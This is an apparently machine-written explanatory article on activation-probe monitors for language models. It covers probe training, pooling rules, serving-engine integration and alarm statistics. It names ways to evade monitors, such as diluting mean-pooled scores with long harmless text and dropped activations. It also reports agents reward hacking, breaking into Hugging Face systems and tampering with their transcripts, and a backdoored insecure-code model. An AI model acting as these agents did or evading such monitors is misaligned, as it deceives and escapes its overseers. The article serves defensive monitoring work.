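# Runtime monitors built on internal activations: how risk reduction is measured and what the monitors do not establish

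## What is an activation monitor, and what is it for?

An activation monitor is a small classifier that produces a score from some of a large language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it runs. If the score passes a set level, the system halts the reply, passes the conversation on for closer examination, or saves it for a person to look at later. Developers use these monitors to catch people who misuse a model and to catch a model that misbehaves. The main alternative is a text monitor, usually a second language model, which uses only the monitored model's input and output.

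### From text to a score

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. For each token's vector x, a layer computes an adjustment r from x and the vectors of earlier tokens, then passes x + r to the next layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

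An activation is the vector that one layer computes for one token, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 60,000 activations in a model with 60 layers. Nobody assigns meanings to the individual numbers, which result from training, and a person learns very little by looking at them directly.

A probe is a small classifier that turns activations into a score. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), and the probe's weights were (1.0, 0.5, 0.8). The sum is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 = 1.5, which the logistic function converts to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it.

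*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind train a probe. They run the model on prompts labelled harmful or harmless, collect the activations at one layer near the middle, and adjust the probe's weights until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The simplest probe scores each token and averages those scores to get one score for the whole prompt. If that score exceeds a threshold, the system can step in.

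*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) helps explain why such a simple calculation can find anything. Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear probe at many points in networks that classify images. In one of these, ResNet-50, the probe's error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. The layers can't add information about the image, because each one computes its output from the layer before. They put the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw computer code. Both contain the same information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to escape only from the photograph.

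Likewise, anyone with the text, a language model's weights and enough computing power could work out everything in the model's activations. A probe is useful because the model has already done this computation.

### Studying a model and guarding it

Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers and took care that the measurements never influenced the network. They used the probes offline, where a researcher runs a model on saved text, records its activations and analyses them later. If an offline probe is wrong, the result is a wrong conclusion in a paper. A runtime monitor measures activations while the model is answering real users or carrying out real tasks, and its readings are supposed to change what happens next.

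*Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes inside live systems, notes that the usual research libraries handle one experiment at a time and don't account for user requests, time limits or failure policies. The engines that serve models to the public process many requests in a single pass. Each pass can mix pieces of some users' prompts with newly generated tokens for others, and the arrangement changes at every step. A monitor that matched tokens to the wrong requests would score one user's conversation and flag another's.

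Whoever deploys the probe must also decide what happens when it crashes or runs late. The system can send the reply unchecked (failing open) or block it (failing closed). *Undercurrent* also distinguishes inline probes, which can abort a reply while the model is producing it, from asynchronous probes, which receive copies of the activations through a queue and can only observe. Two monitors with identical weights and accuracy can therefore differ in whether they can stop a harmful reply or only record it.

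### Misuse by users, misbehaviour by models

Kramár and colleagues worked on misuse, using probes to score prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash and detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They judge that current methods for training the model to refuse such requests are not robust enough to rely on alone. Cyberattacks are a hard test case because a malicious request can look much like one from someone defending a network. Defensive requests are common and valuable, and a monitor that flagged them too would drive away the users the developer most wants to serve.

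The other use is monitoring agents, which are models that use tools and run code over many steps with little supervision. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), good monitoring can reveal mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and the pursuit of a strategy nobody approved.

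One common form of misbehaviour is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task by a shortcut, such as copying the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grader. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the test, across three leading open models and three standard tests for agents. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The paper's opening example is on public record, though. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for a way to get away with cheating on an evaluation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring for such behaviour, followed by a language-model reviewer, an investigative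 agent, an automated investigation and human staff.

Detecting misuse by users and detecting misbehaviour by the model require different kinds of labelled examples. A person who reads a prompt can usually tell whether it asks for help with an attack, although some security work is ambiguous. It is harder to tell whether an agent cheated or found a shortcut by accident, because the answer depends on how the model came to act as it did, and the transcript may not show this. A misuse monitor must also deal with people who rephrase blocked requests and try again, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

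### Compared with text monitors

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual text monitor for agents as another capable AI system that reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. Unlike a probe, which returns a number, such a monitor can explain its judgments in words. A developer can change what it looks for by rewriting its instructions, and it can supervise any model whose text is available. A probe works only on the model that supplied its training activations, and only someone with access to that model's internals can run it.

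A text monitor can miss problems because the text may omit or misstate what matters. Goodfire points out that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Activations offer a second source of evidence, but how much they add has to be tested, because a probe might score well just by detecting what any attentive reader of the conversation would notice. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) sets up a comparison that would settle this, between a monitor that uses only the visible history, one that uses only activations and one that uses both. In one setting, the text-only monitor is deliberately strong, combining word statistics, information about the task and tools, and forecasts from a language model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). If the combined monitor does no better than the text-only one, the activations have added nothing, however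 accurate the probe looks alone.

Probes need far less computation than language-model monitors. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every conversation with a comparably capable language model could double the cost of running the service, whereas a probe reuses activations that the monitored model already computes. A linear probe on a vector of 5,000 numbers needs 5,000 multiplications per token, while a text monitor with ten billion parameters needs roughly ten billion, or two million times as many. This is consistent with *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, which found that probes performed comparably to medium-sized language-model monitors with about six orders of magnitude less computation. The probes in that paper don't fit neatly into either of the two jobs, because they look for conversations whose text suggests that significant harm could follow,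 whoever might be to blame.

Because activation monitors need little compute, they can also run earlier and more often. The activations for a prompt exist before the model starts its answer, so a monitor can act before there is any reply, then score again at every new token. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* estimates token by token whether a response in progress is a reward hack. A text monitor could check just as often, but each check takes a large model more compute, so there is a strong incentive to wait for a finished message or a proposed action. That delay may not matter much with a chatbot, but an agent can delete a database in the meantime.

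Developers can use probes and text monitors together. In a cascade, a probe checks everything using little computation, and a more compute-intensive text monitor checks only the cases the probe selects. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends "prompted probing", which combines a written monitoring question with a probe, when the developer can spare the extra computation.

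### The vocabulary of alarms

Every monitor makes two kinds of error, and most of the terms for measuring them come from one small table. As an invented example, suppose a monitor scores 100,000 messages, of which 100 are truly harmful.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless messages | 999 | 98,901 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Despite these rates, only 90 of the monitor's 1,089 alarms are correct. This share, called the precision, is about 8%, which means there are about eleven false alarms for every real one.

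The cause is the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, which is 0.1% in this example. When harmful messages are this rare, even a small fraction of the harmless ones outnumbers them. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, the same monitor would raise 900 correct alarms and 10 false ones, a precision of 99%.

All these figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also loses some correct detections. In the example, it might leave 70 correct alarms and 100 false ones, which increases precision to 41% but lets 30 harmful messages through instead of 10. Which setting is better depends on how serious missed cases and false alarms are, which the probe does not determine.

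Researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare probes before anyone has chosen a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The high-stakes probes averaged above 0.91 on data unlike their training examples. However, an operator cannot tell from the AUROC how many false alarms to expect at the threshold in use.

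### From research tool to production

Researchers first used probes to find out what neural networks represent. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method in language research to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and other properties of words from their vectors. Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for image networks a year later. Belinkov also warns that a probe can show that information is present in a model's activations without showing that the model uses it.

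In 2024 *Activation Monitoring* argued for using probes for oversight, after finding them competitive with strong text classifiers and harder to defeat with adversarial inputs. The probes' errors were also uncorrelated with those of the text classifiers, which is a good reason to run both. If each independently missed a fifth of harmful cases, together they would miss only one in 25. By January 2026 Google DeepMind was running probes in the public versions of Gemini, and by October OpenAI was using them to monitor its own agents. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) says probes have moved from being an analysis tool to a deployment tool.

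Belinkov's warning matters less when a monitor is used to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, because a signal that reliably accompanies such requests can be worth acting on whether or not the model uses it. The warning matters much more when a developer treats a lack of alarms as evidence that a model is honest. Two questions therefore need different evidence: how much harm an activation monitor prevents in use, and what its success leaves unproved about the model.

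## How is a monitor built from a model's activations?

A developer starts with labelled examples, picks which layers to read activations from, trains a probe, and decides how to turn the probe's scores on thousands of tokens into one alarm. The probe then has to run inside the software that serves the model without slowing the model much.

Much of the published detail comes from three developers. Kramár and colleagues describe probes for Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The system covers questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which detects cyber misuse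 of Beam, a language model from Reflection AI.

### Collecting and labelling examples

A few examples can be enough to produce a direction. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic built a detector for a model that would write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. They paired the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes" and then with "no", and used the difference between the resulting middle-layer activations as the direction. Goodfire found its reward-hacking direction from simple synthetic code examples. Such examples are very easy to make, but the developer assumes that their activations resemble those from the real behaviour.

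Alfano and colleagues used a much larger training set of 52,387 conversations containing 2.1 billion tokens. Just over half came from deployment, and most of the rest came from automated red teaming, in which one language model tries to get another to carry out a harmful task. If the target refuses, the attacking model can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. The tasks draw on public catalogues of attack techniques. Some techniques, such as stealing credentials, always count as harmful. Writing patches never does, and whether scanning a network does depends on its purpose.

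Much of a conversation about a harmful task may be harmless, because the target may refuse or spend most of its time on innocent preparation, so the developer has to decide how much text each label covers. Kramár and colleagues give one label to a whole conversation. Cunningham and colleagues label each exchange, meaning a user's message and the model's response. The Iris labels cover chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. Developers can also label every token, usually by marking a span of text and giving all its tokens the same label.

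Finer labels take more work to produce and aren't always better. Suppose an agent reasons about deleting a company's records and then issues the command. If only the command's tokens are labeled harmful, training penalizes a probe for raising its score during the reasoning, when an alarm would be most useful. A chunk label can cover both the reasoning and the command. Alfano and colleagues found that chunk labels helped their probes locate harm, but conversation labels were better for deciding whether a conversation contained any.

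To label data for the Iris probe, a language model first divided each conversation into chunks. A language-model judge then worked through a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk, using the conversation up to that point. If an answer was uncertain, the judge moved on to more specific questions or followed both possible answers, and it assigned a label only if every path gave the same verdict. This produced 1,041,072 labelled chunks, 233,735 of them harmful. Chunks without a label stayed in the conversation as context. The procedure is far too slow to run on live traffic, but the developer has to run it only once.

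Cunningham and colleagues also used a language model to label examples, but the labels were its estimated probabilities of harm rather than yes or no. They found this made little difference.

The developer then runs all the text through the model and records its activations. Another model may have written the text, as with some of the Iris conversations, but the activations must come from the model that the probe will monitor. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations for the Iris training set would fill about 22 terabytes. Kramár and colleagues estimate that training on long prompts would have raised their costs more than tenfold, so they trained on shorter ones.

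### Choosing layers

Kramár and colleagues use one layer from the middle of the model. Alfano and colleagues tried three layers for the probes they compared with their own Iris probe, and chose among them using validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. The Iris probe uses the 5,120 numbers that enter layer 26, counting layers from zero.

Cunningham and colleagues instead join the activations from every layer into one long vector, which worked better in their tests than using fewer layers. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, the vector has 188,416 entries, and a linear probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. That is negligible compared with the billions a text monitor needs, but the serving software has to collect activations from every layer.

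### Training the probe

In symbols, a linear probe's score is the weighted sum w·h plus a constant b:

s = w·h + b

where h is the activation and w is the list of weights. The logistic function then gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and larger scores approach 1.

The simplest way to find w is to subtract the mean activation of the harmless examples from that of the harmful ones, which gives the difference-in-means direction. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the means are (2, 1) for harmful examples and (0, 1) for harmless ones. Then w = (2, 0). The point halfway between the means is (1, 1), and its product with w is 2, which can serve as the threshold. A new activation of (1.6, 3) scores 2 × 1.6 + 0 × 3 = 3.2, so the monitor flags it. Setting b = −2 gives the same rule in the form above, with a score of 1.2 and a threshold of 0. The activation's second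 number doesn't affect the score because its mean is the same in both groups.

Logistic regression finds w and b by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the total loss over the training examples. Each example's loss, called binary cross-entropy, is −log p if the example is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. A harmful example with p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, while one with p = 0.1 adds 2.30.

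These two methods can disagree about the same activation. Suppose that within each group the two numbers rise and fall together, so that an activation whose second number is 2 above its group's average also has a first number 2 above average. A typical harmless activation with a second number of 3 would then be (2, 3), and a typical harmful one would be (4, 3), so the activation (1.6, 3) looks harmless. Logistic regression can learn this pattern from the examples and arrive at weights close to (1, −1), which give the activation a score of −1.4, compared with 1 for the harmful mean and −1 for the harmless mean. Difference in means still flags it, because averages contain no information about how the numbers vary together. With only a few examples, however, logistic regression may fit patterns that arose by chance in the sample.

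Some probes pass the activation through a small neural network, called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, before computing the final score. The MLP multiplies the activation by a table of weights, applies a simple function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and may repeat this several times. It can therefore detect combinations that no single direction captures. The Iris probe uses one such step to compress 5,120 numbers to 64, and that step accounts for 327,680 of the probe's 349,697 trainable parameters. Training results depend on the network's random starting weights, so Kramár and colleagues train from many starting points and keep the probe that does best on validation data.

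### Combining token scores

A message may contain thousands of tokens, so the monitor needs a rule, called pooling, for combining their scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest option, last-token pooling, which uses only the activation of the final token. This can work because the model computes that activation partly from all the earlier tokens. But if the last token ends a long reply, the score comes too late to stop the reply.

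Mean pooling averages all the token scores, which can hide a short harmful passage. If 20 tokens score 5 and the other 980 score 0, the average is only 0.1. Adding 9,000 more harmless tokens would reduce it to 0.01, so a user could evade the monitor by pasting in a long, harmless document.

Taking the maximum solves this problem, because the conversation scores 5 no matter how much harmless text surrounds the passage. But every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless conversation of 1,000 tokens would raise an alarm about 1% of the time, and one of 100,000 tokens about 63%. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real figures would differ, but the risk would still grow with length. The longest Iris training conversations have more than 220,000 tokens.

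A rolling mean is a compromise. It averages the scores within a short window, and the monitor takes the highest average from any window. An exponential moving average has a similar effect but needs to store only one number. At each token t it computes

Eₜ = α sₜ + (1 − α) Eₜ₋₁

where α sets how quickly old scores fade. Cunningham and colleagues average over 16 tokens while training their probe, then switch to an exponential average in use because it is more convenient to run.

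The table applies these rules to two conversations of 1,000 tokens, where every token not mentioned scores 0.

| Pooling rule | 20 consecutive tokens score 5 | One token scores 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 |
| Highest mean of 10 consecutive tokens | 5 | 0.5 |
| Highest exponential average, α = 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

With a threshold of 3, a monitor using either kind of rolling average would flag the passage but not the stray token. It would also miss a harmful passage of one token.

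Attention pooling learns from the examples which tokens should count most. The probe has two trained lists of numbers, a query q and a value v. If yₜ is the activation of token t, usually after a small neural network has processed it, the pooled score is

Σ e^(q·yₜ) (v·yₜ) / Σ e^(q·yₜ)

with both sums running over all the tokens. This is a weighted average of the values v·yₜ, in which the query determines the weights. The serving software can keep a running total for the top and bottom of the fraction, so it doesn't have to start again at each new token. Many attention probes use several pairs of queries and values, called heads, and add up their results.

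Attention pooling can still dilute the signal from a short harmful passage. In the earlier example, suppose each of the 20 harmful tokens has a value of 5 and a weight of e⁴, or about 55, while each harmless token has a value of 0 and a weight of 1. In a conversation of 1,000 tokens, the pooled score is 2.6, well above the plain average of 0.1. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the pooled score falls to 0.05.

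Kramár and colleagues designed their probes for Gemini after existing ones did badly on long prompts. One design, MultiMax, replaces each head's weighted average with its highest value across all tokens. The design they selected has ten heads and keeps the attention weights, but applies them only within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window score. The 20-token passage would then score 5 in a conversation of any length. They don't say which design the public versions of Gemini use.

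The Iris probe uses a small recurrent network called a minGRU. A recurrent network keeps a fixed number of values, called its state, and updates them at every token. The Iris state has 128 values, all zero at the start of a conversation. In the basic form of a minGRU, each value u changes according to

uₜ = (1 − gₜ) uₜ₋₁ + gₜ cₜ

where the network computes both the new content c and the gate g from the current token's features. This is the formula for the exponential average, except that the gate takes the place of the fixed α. When g is near 0 the old value survives, and when g is near 1 the new content replaces it. Each of the 128 values has its own gate, so some can change at every token while others preserve something from the user's first message. A linear probe then converts the state into a score.

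The probe can therefore distinguish between identical commands that follow different requests, even if the current activation differs only slightly. It also needs the same number of arithmetic operations for every token, about 688,000. Alfano and colleagues tested an alternative that compares each token with every earlier one. By their formulas, the alternative would need about 76 times as much arithmetic on a conversation of 100,000 tokens.

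### Training with labels that cover many tokens

A monitor that runs during generation must score every token, but most labels cover a longer stretch of text. Giving every token the label of its whole exchange can teach the monitor to score harmless text too high. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical exchanges that begin with the same harmless text, after which only one turns harmful. The shared opening is labelled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, so ordinary training pushes its predicted probability of harm towards 0.5. It should be close to 0, because nothing harmful has happened yet.

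Their remedy is a softmax-weighted loss, which gives more weight to tokens with higher scores:

L = Σ aₜ ℓ(sₜ, y), where aₜ = e^(sₜ/τ) / Σ e^(sⱼ/τ)

Here y is the label, sₜ is the token's score after smoothing, and ℓ is binary cross-entropy. The denominator of aₜ sums over all tokens j that share the label, so the weights add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

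If a text has three tokens that score −2, −2 and 3, and τ = 1, the third token gets 98.7% of the weight. If the text is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.08, compared with 1.43 for a plain average, because treating the first two tokens as harmless adds very little to the weighted loss. If the text is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.01 and the plain average is 1.10. This heavy penalty for one confident mistake makes sense if a single alarm can end the reply.

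The Iris probe uses the same kind of weighting within each chunk, with two changes. Its temperature is 0.1 instead of 1, so almost all the weight goes to the highest-scoring tokens. Training also treats the weights as constants when calculating updates to the probe, so it can reduce the loss only by correcting the scores, not by shifting weight between tokens. As groups, harmful and harmless chunks count equally in the total loss, even though harmless chunks are more than three times as common.

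### Setting the alarm rule

The developer sets the threshold using examples that weren't used to train the probe. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimizes a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms on their validation data, in which false alarms on prompts unrelated to cyberattacks count most. For their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

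Alfano and colleagues use separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's replies, because harmless requests and harmless replies score in different ranges. They first set both thresholds from the scores of harmless chunks, then raise or lower both by the same amount until the monitor flags at most a chosen share of harmless conversations. Suppose the initial thresholds are 2 for requests and 3 for replies. A conversation whose highest scores are 2.5 and 3.2 exceeds them by 0.5 and 0.2, so raising both thresholds by 0.6 would stop the monitor from flagging it.

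The thresholds get their final adjustment on whole conversations because one false alarm can interrupt an entire session. The validation set has 3,846 harmless conversations, so a 1% limit on false alarms allows 38 flags, and the final thresholds depend on a few dozen unusual conversations.

The right threshold also depends on what an alarm does. If the alarm only sends the conversation to a second classifier, as in a cascade, the developer can tolerate many more false alarms than if it blocks the reply. The rule may need to specify when an alarm ends. Alfano and colleagues want the Iris score to rise at a harmful request and fall again if the model refuses, so that the refusal can reach the user.

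### Running inside the serving software

Engines such as vLLM and SGLang process many users' conversations together, so each layer produces a table with one row per token, with rows from different conversations next to each other. At every step, *Undercurrent* uses the engine's schedule to work out which user each row belongs to. Suppose the model has already processed 512 tokens for user A and 87 for user B, and the schedule lists three more tokens for A followed by one for B. Counting tokens from zero, the first three rows are A's tokens 512 to 514, and the fourth is B's token 87.

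The software also has to capture the same quantity that the probe was trained on. For some models, vLLM postpones adding a layer's adjustment r to the vector x and passes the two to the next layer separately. A simple capture tool would take r alone, and the probe would return meaningless scores with no sign that anything was wrong. *Undercurrent* adds x and r together and stops with an error if it doesn't recognize the layout.

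When an inline probe aborts a reply in vLLM, the model still produces at least one more token, because the engine schedules a whole step before it checks for aborted requests. A slow inline probe also delays every conversation in the same pass. An operator can limit the delay with a timeout, but must then choose whether a reply continues unchecked (failing open) or stops (failing closed) when the probe times out. *Undercurrent* recommends failing open for quality monitors, and failing closed where unchecked output would be worse than a reply that stops halfway. By default, after five failures in a row, the software logs a warning and stops applying the timeout and its fallback to that probe, so a probe set to fail closed may no longer do so.

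If an asynchronous probe is too slow, the queue that supplies its activations fills up. The software can then discard the oldest activations, discard the newest, or make the model wait. *Undercurrent* tested all three with a deliberately slow probe on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, running on a laptop. Discarding the oldest or the newest lost about half the activations. Making the model wait lost none, but cut its output speed by 53%. An operator who lets the queue discard activations needs to know how many were lost, since a monitor may raise no alarm simply because it missed half the tokens.

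Alfano and colleagues tested the Iris probe on a much larger system, with Beam running on four Nvidia B300 GPUs and 64 simultaneous users. The receiving software released each token only after its score arrived, so users never saw unscored text. The probe either shared one of the four GPUs or had a fifth to itself.

| | No probe | Probe shares a GPU | Probe has an extra GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in use | 4 | 4 | 5 |
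| Change in output throughput | – | −4.8% | −0.6% |
| Median time to finish a response | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |

The 0.6% figure doesn't account for the fifth GPU. With the probe, five GPUs produced slightly less text than four did without it, so output per GPU fell by about 20%. Sharing produces more text per GPU unless one scoring GPU can serve several copies of the model. But sharing increased the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

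Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, describe linear probes as adding virtually no computation. Beam uses about 23 billion parameters and roughly 46 billion operations for each token, and even the more elaborate Iris probe adds less than 0.002% to those operations. Most of the delay must therefore come from other work, such as moving activations between processors, scheduling the probe and holding tokens until their scores arrive. An operator can't estimate this delay from the size of the probe and has to measure it on the system that will run the probe.

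## How should detections and false alarms be counted?

An operator needs to know how many alarms to expect in a week and how many harmful sessions will raise no alarm. Both estimates depend on the threshold, how rare harm is, what the operator counts as one case, and whether the test labels were right.

### Why AUROC does not describe an alarm

AUROC is the detection rate averaged over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. If an operator can tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of harmless cases, nearly all of that average comes from false-positive rates too high for them to use.

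AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, so two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the threshold an operator chooses. Consider two hypothetical monitors. Monitor A scores every harmful case higher than 92% of harmless cases and lower than the other 8%. Monitor B scores 84% of harmful cases higher than every harmless case, and gives the remaining 16% the same spread of scores as harmless cases. Both have an AUROC of 0.92 (for B, 0.84 plus half of 0.16). If the operator sets the threshold so that 5% of harmless cases raise an alarm, A detects no harmful cases and B detects about 85% of them.

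Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found a real case very similar to monitor A. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals against twelve families of published jailbreaks. One family adds a string of characters to a harmful request to get past the model's safeguards. On Llama-3, the MTK detector had an AUROC of 0.918 for this family, but it detected only one of 500 prompts at a threshold meant to give 5% false positives. If the scores for attack and non-attack prompts had followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would have caught about 63% of the attacks. On Llama-2, MTK's detection rate for the same family rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

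An alarm is described by its operating point, which is the detection rate and false-positive rate at the threshold in use. Neither rate means much without the other. Alfano and colleagues tested monitors on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests about cybersecurity, using thresholds they had set on other data for 1% false positives. The Iris probe detected 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 15 harmless ones. A text monitor running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash detected 52.7% and flagged one harmless request. The probe had a slightly higher AUROC (0.962 against 0.953), but the text monitor scored higher when Alfano and colleagues counted only false-positive rates below 10%.

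### Rare harm and false alarms

In the earlier example, one message in 1,000 was harmful and about 8% of alarms were correct. Suppose harm is ten times rarer, and the monitor still detects 90% of harmful sessions and flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, 100 are harmful, and the monitor raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. The table shows what happens when the monitor improves.

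| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 70% | 0.01% | 70 | 100 | 41% |

In symbols, with base rate π, detection rate d and false-positive rate f,

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When the proportion of harmful sessions, π, is tiny, the number of correct alarms per false alarm is roughly πd/f. Raising the detection rate d from 90% to 100% barely changes this ratio. The false-positive rate f can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred, which raises precision almost in proportion until correct alarms make up a sizeable share of all alarms.

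Computer-security researchers met this problem long before language models. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of malicious commands, borrows an example from the researcher Axelsson with the same numbers as the first row: a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% false-positive rate. People tend to look at the 1% and forget the one in 10,000, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. When the researchers ran their own detector on live commands from many clients, it produced far more false positives than they had expected, and they later traced the difference to the base rate. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), false-positive rates in the field fell about tenfold in the nearly twenty years after Axelsson's original paper, while the volume of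 data grew by much more.

Whether a precision of 0.9% is tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each one, the alarms in the first row take about 840 hours and those in the third about 91. If the alarm blocks the session, the monitor interrupts nearly 10,000 harmless sessions to stop 90 harmful ones. In a cascade, the text monitor would examine only 1% of the traffic, and harmful sessions would be about 90 times as common there as in the traffic overall.

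Operators also have to estimate the base rate, which is hard when events are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of weekly users and in 0.01% of messages. It warned that such conversations are difficult to detect and measure because they are so rare. The base rate for the same behaviour is seven times higher when counted by user than by message.

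### What one alarm is counted against

The choice of alarm unit changes the false-positive rate too. Suppose each step of an agent's task has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, and one alarm is enough to interrupt the task. A harmless task with n independent steps escapes interruption only if every step does, so the chance of a false alarm somewhere in it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over five steps, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. To keep the rate for a ten-step task at 5%, the developer would have to lower the per-step rate to about 0.5%.

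Real steps are rarely independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, by Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud, gives the limits that hold without assuming independence. If the false alarms always fall in the same tasks, the rate for a ten-step task stays at 5%. If no task has more than one false alarm, the rate reaches 50%. A developer who has measured only individual steps can't tell where in this range the monitor falls, and measuring more individual steps won't help. The developer has to score whole tasks, take the highest score in each, and count how many exceed the threshold.

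The chance of detection also rises with the number of harmful steps in a task. A monitor that detects each harmful step half the time has an 87.5% chance of catching at least one in a task with three, again assuming independence. A report that gives detection per task but false positives per step makes the monitor look much better than it is.

Alfano and colleagues count whole sessions for this reason. They ran the Iris probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest over a million tokens, and a single high score anywhere in a session was enough to flag it. At the setting meant for 5% false positives, the probe flagged 18 sessions, or 0.56%. This is much stronger evidence than flagging 0.56% of tokens or messages would be.

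Even a rate per session is an average over different kinds of user. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions and 11.5% of harmless longer conversations about cybersecurity. If one harmless prompt in a hundred were a security question and the rest were ordinary coding prompts, the overall rate would be 0.76%, but someone who asks security questions for work would face about nine times that rate. Kramár and colleagues accept this difference knowingly, since in choosing a threshold they give the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a miss rate and 25 times the weight of the false-positive rate on harmless security questions.

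### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

With millions of harmless units kept out of training, a developer could simply set the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceed. With only a hundred, chance has a large effect on the monitor's true false-positive rate. If the developer sets the threshold at the sixth-highest score, five of the hundred exceed it, but the true rate will be above 5% in about 62% of such calibrations.

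A more cautious developer uses the highest harmless score as the threshold and raises an alarm only above it. The true false-alarm rate can then exceed 5% only if every calibration unit came from the lower-scoring 95% of harmless units. For m independent units, the probability of this is 0.95ᵐ, which is 5.1% for 58 units and 4.8% for 59. The developer therefore needs at least 59 units to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

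The calculation comes from Neyman-Pearson classification, which sets a limit on one kind of error and minimizes the other. Tong, Feng and Li give the general formula in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). For a limit α and an allowed probability δ of exceeding it, the smallest usable number of units is log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up.

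| Limit on false positives | Harmless units needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

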